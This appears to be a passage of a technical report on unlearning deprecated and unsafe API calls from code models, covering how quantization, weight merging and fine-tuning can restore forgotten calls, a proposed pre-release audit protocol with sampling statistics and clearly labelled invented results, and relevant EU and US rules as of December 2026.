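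How the original model learned the target also matters. One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets consisted of random birthdays they had taught the model through fine-tuning. Its first version had duplicate names with different birthdays. According to a correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, once they fixed this, their method could no longer recover the birthdays after unlearning. The results for the three datasets of pretrained knowledge did not change.

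Unlearning may therefore really have removed the birthdays from the weights. This is encouraging, but it also means an experiment with a newly invented Python library could make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for torch.svd.

### Rounding the weights to four bits

Compression can bring knowledge back without any training at all. Quantization stores each weight as one of a few evenly spaced values. With N bits, a common version is

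Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in a block. If this is 0.8, the 4-bit step Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both values round to 0.5, so in 4 bits the change is gone. In 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the two weights round to 0.51875 and 0.53125, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) calls the 4-bit effect bucket collapse.

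If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere within a rounding interval of width Δ, a change of size δ smaller than Δ alters its rounded value with probability δ/Δ. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight of Llama-3.1-8B by about 10⁻⁶, while the intervals of a common 4-bit format are about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ wide. At those sizes, only about one weight in 840 would differ after rounding.

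This is only part of the explanation, because a weight that does cross a boundary jumps by a full step. Averaged over many weights, the rounded model still moves by about δ per weight. Rounding therefore adds a lot of noise to the update, and unlearning fails if it depended on an exact pattern of small changes. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this view, tracing the failure to sharp directions in the forget loss that make forgetting vulnerable to quantization noise.

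### How much quantization restores

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) was the first large test of whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge. It used MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that also protect other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits changed little. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, did no better than simple rounding.

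These are their results for the Harry Potter novels. "Copying" measures how closely a model continues passages from the books, and "knowledge" measures how well it answers questions about them. Both scores go up to 100.

| Model | Copying, full precision → 4-bit | Knowledge, full precision → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
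| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL constraint | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |

The 83% probably overstates how much came back, because it doesn't subtract what a model can answer without training on the forget set. In their worked example, Zhang and colleagues divide the quantized unlearned model's score by the quantized original's. By that measure, even the retrained model "retains" 24.1/36.8, or 65%, of the knowledge about the novels.

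With the retrained model as a control, the gradient difference model quantized to 4 bits has 76% of the recoverable knowledge but only 6% of the recoverable copying. For NPO, the figures are 61% and 73%. Gradient difference, the method with the best trade-off on deprecated APIs, therefore looks fragile when measured by knowledge and robust when measured by copying. The copying score requires long passages, so it is a poor guide to a call as short as `torch.svd`.

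The objection about injected information hardly applies to quantization, because rounding the weights adds no facts as long as any calibration text excludes the target. *Open-MMUnlearning* therefore recommends quantization as a test, but counts a recovery only if unrelated abilities don't improve similarly. This condition matters in Zhang and colleagues' data, because quantizing the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL constraint made it more like the original in general. Its score on material it was supposed to keep also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3.

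### Later tests and remedies for quantization

Later work repeats the finding on other models. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters, which Liu and colleagues also used on code. No method combined strong forgetting, good general ability and robustness to 4-bit quantization. In a sweep over many settings, accuracy on the retain set collapsed once a model became robust, and further tuning didn't help. To address this, Khan and Sohel propose training with the 4-bit rounding already in place.

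Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a larger learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered the knowledge score after quantization from 33.7 to 4.8. But even at full precision, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. *Forgetting That Sticks* instead sets a minimum size for each weight change so that it survives rounding. This guarantees that the weights remain different after rounding, but not that the forgotten knowledge stays inaccessible.

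One newer method did well without such a large reported drawback. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a knowledge score of 28.80 on MUSE's news articles after 4-bit quantization, 9.43 points higher than at full precision but still below the 35.35 of a quantized retrained model.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes the model's activations while it runs, so there is no weight update for rounding to erase. But anyone with the model files can leave this step out, just as they can leave out a separate adapter.

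There seems to be no published test of quantizing a code model after it has unlearned deprecated calls. The models in *Suppression is not Deletion* were already quantized, so they don't show what happens when a developer unlearns at full precision and a customer then quantizes the result. Adapters on code models may also change weights by more than the 10⁻⁶ estimated for Llama. A developer can check whether the changes survive quantization by counting the weights whose 4-bit values differ after unlearning.

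### Merging with another model

Programmers also combine models that share an ancestor by averaging their weights. Let θ₀ be the original weights, U the change from unlearning and F the change from someone else's fine-tuning of the original model. An equal average gives

½(θ₀ + U) + ½(θ₀ + F) = θ₀ + ½U + ½F.

Merging with another fine-tuned model in this way removes half of the unlearning update. If the log-odds of `svd` changed in proportion to the weights, a probability that unlearning had lowered from 0.50 to 0.05 would rise to 0.19. The other model's fine-tuning could raise it further, especially if it included old PyTorch code. Real networks aren't linear, so the merged model has to be tested to find the actual rate. Merging an adapter into its own base model, by contrast, keeps the whole update.

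### Unlearning designed to resist relearning

Several methods try to make forgetting harder to reverse. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* uses sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the worst forget loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ).

Here δ is a later change such as fine-tuning. The method protects against changes about as large as those it trained for, but longer fine-tuning can move the weights further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that both ordinary and sharpness-aware methods mainly change the strongest directions in a model's activations, and that relearning easily reverses those changes. Its own method also changes weaker directions, which left accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions markedly lower after relearning.

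JensUn, which trains a model towards a refusal, has some of the best results against fine-tuning. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model unlearned for 400 steps revealed only 3% of the forgotten facts after fine-tuning on either unrelated data or the retain set. In a harder test on three held-out topics from the forget set, the model revealed 5% after 200 steps of relearning and 15% after 1,000. A comparison with a never-trained model would show whether that 15% is old knowledge.

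Qian and colleagues' layered unlearning addresses the shared mechanism they suspect. They divide the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first forgets A while keeping B and C, then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. Each stage should create a separate block, so that undoing one leaves the others in place.

They tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta with WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on one part and testing on another.

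| Fine-tuned on → tested on | RMU, after question training, % | Layered RMU, after question training, % | RMU, after raw-text training, % | Layered RMU, after raw-text training, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

Layered unlearning kept accuracy on A close to guessing after fine-tuning on questions from C. It didn't protect C, which the model recovered after fine-tuning on A. The protection was also weaker when the fine-tuning used raw text instead of questions. Qian and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on unrelated data, and they say the method needs careful tuning at each stage.

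For code models, layering would help most if the customer's data contained only calls from the later parts. A developer could put tempfile.mktemp in part A, which gets the strongest protection. But an old company repository may contain calls from all three parts, including mktemp itself, in which case layering would have no untouched part to protect.

The relearning-resistant method that researchers have tried on code is MUDMAN, which Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, used to remove Python ability in general. They tested three models with between 14 million and about a billion parameters. The method works as follows:

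1. It copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as someone trying to recover the knowledge would.
2. It computes the unlearning gradient from this copy, in which the dormant knowledge should be active again, and rescales it to a fixed length.
3. It applies that gradient to the main model only at weights where the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign, so the update shouldn't damage what the model needs to keep.

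Sondej and colleagues measured the loss on Python functions after a fixed amount of relearning. Most of the methods they tried raised the loss at first, but relearning usually reversed the increase immediately. MUDMAN outperformed an adapted version of TAR, the previous best method, by 40% overall, and most of the gain came from the third step.

The retain set in the Python test was Wikipedia text, so the models didn't have to keep any programming ability. Removing torch.svd while keeping the closely related torch.linalg.svd is much harder. Sondej and colleagues also didn't hold out part of the forgotten material during relearning, so their test can't show whether the knowledge was removed or only became slower to relearn.

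Resistance to relearning could also be unwelcome in a code model. Customers fine-tune the model so that it learns the calls in their own code, and they may have good reason to use torch.svd there.

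## The tests an audit should run before release

There seems to be no published standard for auditing machine unlearning. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists one standard for assessing the impact of AI systems (ISO/IEC 42005) and another for the competence of people who audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006). Neither sets tests for whether a model has unlearned something. Researchers have no common standard either, which makes their results hard to compare, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. The protocol below is therefore a proposal drawn from the experiments, and its sample sizes and limits are suggestions.

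### Choosing tests to fit the claim

Each of the three claims a developer could make about an unlearned model needs all the tests of the weaker ones and some more.

| Claim | Tests to add | Models to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour: the model rarely writes the call | Direct prompts like those in the forget set, and held-out contexts | Original and unlearned |
| Durability: the effect survives changes | Changed prompts, relearning, and the exact compressed version the developer will ship | Original and unlearned |
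| Deletion: the knowledge is gone | Probes, and relearning tested on held-out APIs | Original, unlearned and never-trained control |

Every claim also needs tests for side effects, because a model that writes only line breaks would pass everything in the table.

The developer should write down the claim and its numerical limits before seeing any results. Otherwise, after finding that the model writes a call in 4% of completions, they may be tempted to set the limit at 5%.

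### Fixing the list and measuring the original model

The audit starts with a list of APIs. Each entry needs the full name, common aliases, the replacement, and the library versions in which the maintainers deprecated and removed the call. For an unsafe call, the entry should also describe the context that makes it unsafe. The list must not change once testing begins, since dropping a few SciPy functions that the model still calls would improve the average score without improving the model.

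The auditor then generates new completions from the original model on the test prompts, with the same settings as the unlearned model. If the auditor reuses the completions used to select the prompts, the starting rate will be too high.

If the original model rarely writes an API call, its absence after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning worked. A model that writes the call in 0.5% of completions has a 22% chance of producing none in 300 completions (0.995³⁰⁰), even without unlearning. The audit therefore needs two sets of prompts. Prompts from ordinary, unfiltered code show how often users will see the call, and prompts that often trigger it in the original model show how much unlearning has changed the model's behavior.

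### Keeping the test prompts secret

Someone outside the team that did the unlearning should collect and keep the test prompts. Testing on the forget set shows only that the unlearning worked on the examples used to train it. Even a random split can put copies of the same function in both the training and test sets, so the auditor should split by repository and remove near-duplicates.

A secret test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tries 20 unlearned versions, each of which writes a deprecated or unsafe call in exactly 1% of completions, and the audit requires no such calls in 300 completions. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. After a failed audit, auditors should test the next version on new prompts.

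The prompts should also come in several formats. Feng and colleagues compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned using RMU and NPO by searching for short strings that would make each model give the right answer. When the models only had to choose a letter, such strings were slightly harder to find for both unlearned versions than for the original. When the models had to write out the answer, the strings were still harder to find for the RMU version on biology and cybersecurity questions, but easier to find for the NPO version. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting a matrix of results across formats.

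For code, the matrix could include half-written functions, requests in plain English, files with import aliases, and old projects. Questions that ask the model to review old code belong in a separate part of the audit, because correct answers about torch.svd are usually desirable there.

### Sampling more than the most likely answer

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can hide a call. Suppose an unlearned model has just written `torch.` and gives `linalg` a probability of 0.75, `matmul` 0.15, `svd` 0.05 and everything else 0.05. Greedy decoding never produces `svd` here, but sampling at temperature 1 produces it one time in 20.

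Many products also set top-p, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, only `linalg` and `matmul` remain, and the deprecated call disappears again. A customer who changes this setting can bring it back. The auditor should therefore test both the settings the product will use and temperature 1 without a top-p limit.

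*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) measured how often repeated sampling reveals facts a model was meant to have unlearned. It sampled 200 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. After unlearning with NPO, a single answer revealed the fact 20.6% of the time, and at least one of 128 answers did so 74.5% of the time. On this benchmark, raising top-p increased leakage much more than raising the temperature.

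However, the score of a model retrained without the facts also rose, from 16.9% to 62.2%, which means much of the increase came from guessing. The original model's score rose from 28.8% to 88.6%. With the retrained model as the control, 31% of the recoverable knowledge remained after NPO when measured with one answer, and 47% when measured with 128.

For a call that is either present or absent, their estimator is simple. If c of n completions of a prompt contain the call, the estimated chance of seeing it at least once in k completions is

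1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one deprecated call in 20 completions, the chance of seeing it in five is 1 − 15/20, or 25%.

Even when the average rate is low, many prompts can produce a deprecated call if a user samples several times. Gradient difference left Qwen2.5-Coder with a deprecated-API rate of 5.42% on Liu and colleagues' forget set. If every prompt had that rate, 1 − (1 − 0.0542)⁵, or 24%, of prompts would yield at least one deprecated call in five samples, which is the maximum for that average. At the other extreme, the model could write the call every time on 5.42% of prompts and never on the rest. The two cases need different repairs, so the auditor should keep the results for each prompt.

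### How many completions are enough

If a model writes a call with probability p, the chance of finding none in n independent completions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound for a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 completions, the bound is 0.99%, so a clean result supports the claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

A rule that allows no calls can fail a good model. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one call in 300 completions is still 26%. The auditor can instead take a larger sample and allow a few calls, as long as they fix the rule in advance.

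| Deprecated calls allowed | Completions needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

All of these numbers assume independent completions, and that assumption is usually the error in the calculation. Three hundred completions of one prompt give little evidence about how the model handles other prompts. Results for prompts about the same API are also correlated, because those prompts depend on much the same knowledge in the model. If unlearning failed for torch.lstsq, it probably failed in many of the functions that need it.

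A standard correction divides the number of completions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of completions per API and ρ is the correlation between two completions for the same API. Liu and colleagues' held-out set for Qwen2.5-Coder has 3,012 prompts with five completions each, but only 70 APIs, so m is about 215. If ρ were 0.1, an invented but modest value, the 15,060 completions would be worth about 670 independent ones for estimating the average. The uneven number of prompts per API lowers this further.

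The auditor should therefore sample by API. If the claim covers a fixed list, each API on it needs its own sample, ideally one completion for each of 300 prompts from different repositories. This is feasible for popular functions. Liu and colleagues found 65,596 candidate functions for 145 API pairs, an average of 452 per pair. Rare APIs are harder to sample. For Qwen2.5-Coder, there were only 69 held-out prompts for all of SciPy, and a clean result on 69 independent completions gives an upper bound of 4.2%. The auditor can write more prompts or report the weaker bound.

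When an auditor tests only some of a library's APIs but makes a claim about the whole library, the sample size is the number of APIs tested. If 81 randomly chosen APIs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of the library's APIs that would fail is 3.6%, however many prompts the auditor ran for each.

### Reporting the worst API

An average across APIs can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a model writes each of 80 deprecated APIs in 2% of completions and another in 100%, the average is 3.2%. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) recommends worst-case measures for privacy, because a good average doesn't help people whose data leaks. Similarly, it doesn't help a team that works mainly with SciPy if the API the model still writes is a SciPy one.

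The audit should therefore require the upper bound for every API to stay below the limit. A long list of APIs doesn't call for a stricter confidence level, because an API whose true rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, however many others pass.

The highest observed rate is a poor estimate of the worst API's true rate. If the true rate were 2% for all 81 APIs and the auditor sampled 50 completions for each, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one API would show a rate of 8% or more. Retesting the APIs with the highest rates on new prompts would show which ones are real problems.

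### Running the code and scanning it

Besides searching for names, the auditor should run a sample of the generated code, including at least a few tasks for every API, using the library version named in the claim. Python can turn deprecation warnings into errors, so that calls that trigger them fail. The name search is still necessary because some maintainers announce a deprecation only in the documentation.

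Each task needs a test that catches the likely mistake. Suppose a model switches to torch.linalg.svd but treats the last output as V instead of Vᴴ. On a square matrix, the program runs without error but gives the wrong answer. A test that multiplies the three factors and compares the product with the original matrix will catch this if the matrix is random, but not if it is the identity, because V and Vᴴ are then the same.

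The auditor should repeat some tasks in a project pinned to an old version, where the deprecated call is correct.

Security scanning should cover the whole output, since a model can avoid a listed call and still write something equally unsafe. After unlearning `tempfile.mktemp`, for example, it might save to the fixed path `/tmp/report.txt`, which an attacker can predict. A static analyser can flag some of these cases, but injection flaws need an exploit test. Flaw rates for both the original and unlearned models should count only code that works.

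### Knowledge holes near the forgotten calls

General benchmarks can miss serious damage from unlearning. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., NeurIPS 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the forget set.

They looked for questions on which the unlearned model failed, in two ways. For "adjacent" questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a forgotten text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients for a cake. For "latent" questions, they trained another model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for valid questions that made the unlearned model fail.

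A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1, which usually means an incomplete or meaningless answer, counts as a failure in the table. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | MMLU, before → after, % | Adjacent questions failed, % | Latent questions failed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain set | 53.5 → 53.6 | 31.7 | 82.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL constraint | 53.5 → 51.6 | 75.2 | 89.4 |
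| Gradient ascent with retain set and random answers | 53.5 → 51.2 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 45.7 | 98.7 |

The original models gave almost no failing answers to the adjacent questions. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored about one point lower on MMLU but failed almost half of the adjacent questions.

The latent figures show that holes exist away from the forgotten topic, but not how often a user would run into one. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that earned the highest reward during the search, so a failure rate close to 100% is expected. The adjacent questions weren't chosen for failure, so they give a better idea of everyday damage, at least near the forgotten topic.

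These were 7-billion-parameter chat models, but Liu and colleagues' results contain a similar case in code. After gradient ascent, DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell only from 57.32% to 56.71%, a difference of one problem out of 164. But on unrelated prompts, its API match with the original model was only 57.01%. The random-label version, which was badly broken, scored 50.23% on that measure. Both models used deterministic decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference.

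An audit for torch.svd should therefore test related code: torch.linalg.svd, numpy.linalg.svd, other matrix functions, and ordinary code that shares variable names with the forget set. An automated search for failures can follow. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of knowledge holes in models that also process images, but it still relies on people to choose the patterns to test.

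Repairing a model's failures after unlearning can create new ones. Ko and colleagues added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned the original model again. For the method with random answers, the share of failed adjacent questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2% in the next round and then fell to 27.6%. A developer who repairs one group of APIs has to test all the others again.

Code migration needs its own test. The auditor gives both models old files and asks them to find and replace the deprecated calls without changing the program's results. Half of the tasks should leave out the names of the deprecated functions, so that the model has to recognise them itself. For unsafe calls, the equivalent test uses matched vulnerable and repaired functions.

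### The relearning test

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes relearning from related material in the prompt from relearning through fine-tuning. The audit's prompts that contain old code already test relearning from the prompt. For fine-tuning, testing one version of the model at one learning rate isn't enough, because how much forgotten material the model recovers depends heavily on the training data and on when the tester stops training.

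| Setting | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Models | Original, unlearned and control, all with identical training |
| Data | 500 examples each of JavaScript, current library code, other deprecated calls, and the target calls |
| Method | Full fine-tuning and LoRA |
| Learning rates | The rate the developer recommends to customers, a third of it, and three times as much |
| Measurements | After 0, 10, 40, 160 and 640 steps |
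| Repeats | Three random seeds |

This comes to 216 runs, which are short and feasible for a 3-billion-parameter model. For a much larger model, the auditor could start with LoRA and the recommended learning rate.

Fine-tuning on the target calls shows what a customer will get after fine-tuning the model on an old repository, but it can't show whether the model recovered the calls or learned them anew. To distinguish the two, the auditor divides the listed APIs into two halves, fine-tunes on one and tests on the other, and then swaps them. Hu and colleagues require that relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. In code, this means removing the held-out names from calls, import lines, comments and documentation in the fine-tuning data.

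Feng and colleagues also recommend an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information a test may add to the model. The number of examples and tokens is a rough but practical measure of that information. They found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so the auditor should include half-written functions in the test if those made up the forget set.

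The control is the hardest part to obtain. A developer that trains its own models could prepare one in advance by removing a few functions from the data of a smaller training run. Others can use an invented library, but the result then applies only to that library. Without a suitable control, an audit can support a claim of durability but not one of deletion.

The next table shows a hypothetical recovery curve, with invented figures, for held-out APIs after fine-tuning on other deprecated calls. The last column gives recoverable knowledge, (u − c)/(o − c), calculated from the deprecated-API rates.

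| Steps | Original, % | Unlearned, % | Control, % | Recoverable share left, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 35 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 60 |
| 160 | 35 | 27 | 9 | 69 |
| 640 | 33 | 26 | 10 | 70 |

The control learns to guess some of the old names, but the unlearned model recovers more of them, and much faster. A test that stopped after 10 steps would have missed most of the recovery. The results would support a claim of deletion only if the unlearned model's curve stayed within a preset margin of the control's throughout.

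### Testing the exact file

The audit has to cover the file customers will download. If a developer publishes a full-precision version and a 4-bit version, the audit should test every API in both and report the results separately, because rounding weights to 4 bits can undo small changes to them. The developer should merge any adapter before the test and record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. Customers who fine-tune a model often compress it afterwards, so at least one test should fine-tune the model and then compress it.

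Audits need to be repeated because maintainers keep deprecating functions. Grimes and colleagues tested repeated unlearning on a small image classifier, removing 1% of the training data each time. One method soon reduced the model to random guessing, while others kept its accuracy steady or improved it. After each round of unlearning, the auditor should retest the APIs from earlier rounds and the model's general abilities.

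### A sample set of results

The following results are invented. They describe an audit of 60 deprecated APIs, with 300 prompts per API and one completion per prompt. All limits were set before the test. "Upper bound" means the highest 95% upper bound among the 60 APIs.

| Test | Original, % | Unlearned, % | Control, % | Limit, % | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, average API | 34 | 0.6 | 0.2 | At most 1 | Pass |
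| Held-out prompts, upper bound | 93 | 4.3 | – | At most 5 | Pass |
| Code that works on the current library | 61 | 60 | – | At least 58 | Pass |
| Working code with a security flaw | 3.9 | 4.0 | – | At most 4.5 | Pass |
| Tasks with neighbouring APIs solved | 72 | 70 | – | At least 69 | Pass |
| Old files migrated correctly | 58 | 55 | – | At least 53 | Pass |
| Old code in the prompt, average API | 71 | 3.2 | – | At most 5 | Pass |
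| 4-bit file, average API | 33 | 0.9 | – | At most 1 | Pass |
| 4-bit file, upper bound | 92 | 11 | – | At most 5 | Fail |
| Held-out APIs after 160 steps on other old calls | 35 | 27 | 9 | At most 12 | Fail |
| Probe accuracy | 97 | 96 | 95 | – | Uninformative |

For the full-precision file, these figures support the claim about default behaviour. The worst API appeared in 7 of its 300 completions, which gives the upper bound of 4.3%, and the side effects stayed within their limits.

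The 4-bit file doesn't support even that claim. Its average looks fine, but the model generates calls to one of the unlearned APIs again. The developer could repair the file, or exclude that API from the claim for this file and disclose the exclusion.

The durability claim also fails. Old code in the prompt did not undo the unlearning, but fine-tuning the model on other deprecated calls raised its deprecated-call rate for the held-out APIs to 27%. A customer could easily do the same by accident when fine-tuning on an old codebase.

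Unlearning did not delete the model's knowledge of those APIs, since the same fine-tuning brought a control model that had never seen them to only 9%. The probe provides no further evidence here because it works almost as well on the control as on the original model.

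## What rules require, and how release decisions can be made

No major law or standard limits how often a code model may write a deprecated call, and none appears to mention machine unlearning. Some do affect how developers document, test and release a model, and the table shows the main ones as of December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | From when | Bearing on generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of these models | August 2025 | No standard for the code a model writes |
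| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Mostly December 2027 | Covers flaws in the product, whoever or whatever wrote the code |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody (voluntary) | July 2024 | Same checks for AI-written and human-written code |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who seek its approval | January 2027, with an agency deadline of January 2028 | None |
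| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | January 2029 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Only through catastrophic risks |

### When unlearning makes someone a provider

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Among other duties, providers must keep the model's documentation up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes ways to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for systemic-risk models only, safety and security.

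Small code models may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to BCLP's law firm summary, *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per training token. For the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, trained on three trillion tokens, this gives 5.4 × 10²² operations, about half the threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would exceed the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³, but its developer could still argue that a model that only writes code is too specialised to count.

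A company that downloads someone else's model and unlearns a few calls almost certainly doesn't become a provider under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes one only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Liu and colleagues needed 8.26 hours on one graphics card to unlearn with gradient difference, which is at most about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the lower fallback threshold.

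If the original developer unlearns part of a model, it is still the same model under the guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The provider should therefore update the existing documentation to describe the change. Publishing the weights for free doesn't avoid the rules, because a free release in the course of commercial activity also counts as placing a model on the market. Releasing a model only outside the EU may not avoid them either. If another company builds the model into a system for the EU market, the original developer is the provider unless it has explicitly excluded EU use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

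The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the finished product. A company that sells software with an injection flaw is responsible for the flaw even if a code model suggested it and the model's developer claimed to have removed such flaws. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Using torch.svd is not a vulnerability, so the Act gives no reason to unlearn it.

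### NIST's advice on secure development

NIST, the US standards agency, has published more practical guidance. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, make no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code, because they assume that developers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. They don't mention unlearning, but several of their recommendations apply to an unlearned model:

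- Retest a model after retraining it or adding new data sources.
- Provide a cryptographic hash or digital signature for the model, and sign later changes.
- Decide in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version.
- Audit the model periodically.
- Test a model from another company before using it, including any adaptation layers, such as a LoRA adapter.

The document mainly covers threats to the model itself, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights. A developer could follow all five recommendations without measuring how often the model writes `tempfile.mktemp`. The document also leaves out deployment and operation, which is when most of the controls outside the weights would run.

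### The 2026 audit laws

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to commission audits. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost 2,000 times the estimated number for StarCoder2. From January 2028, developers of such models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

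The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps to create weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A model that suggests code with an injection flaw to a programmer is not carrying out a cyberattack, so even the largest developers could pass this audit without testing their models for ordinary insecure code.

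California's SB 813 does not require developers to undergo audits. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instructs a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. An audit could still help a developer in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

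Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered AI audits from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law. No state law requires a model to stop using the deprecated function torch.svd, so an audit of deprecated calls would probably not need a registered auditor.

### Hosted models and released weights

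A developer that hosts a model controls its weights, its sampling settings and what happens to its output. If users report that the model has started to write `tempfile.mktemp`, the developer can add a filter the same day or return to an earlier version. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune the model, in which case the audit has to include fine-tuning, but the host can still check what the customers' versions write.

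A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a repaired file, but users don't have to switch. They can also fine-tune, compress or merge the weights, change the sampling settings and remove any filter that came with the model. An audit of released weights therefore has to cover the changes that users are likely to make.

Unlearning an open model such as StarCoder2 only helps people who choose to use the unlearned version, because the original is already public.

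### Replacing deprecated calls after generation

A program can also repair the model's output without changing the weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to do this in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, an earlier version of their ICSE study. Both start by searching a completion for any API on a list of deprecated calls and their replacements.

REPLACEAPI deletes the deprecated API's name and everything after it, inserts the replacement's name, and has the model write the rest of the line. INSERTPROMPT adds a comment to the prompt that contains the rejected line, a note that the API is deprecated, and an instruction to use the replacement and revise the arguments and return value. The model then rewrites the line.

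They tested both on prompts from up-to-date code where the model had written the deprecated call. "Fixed" is the share of new completions that use the replacement, and "exact" is the share that match the programmer's own line.

| Model | REPLACEAPI, fixed, % | REPLACEAPI, exact, % | INSERTPROMPT, fixed, % | INSERTPROMPT, exact, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 8.9 |
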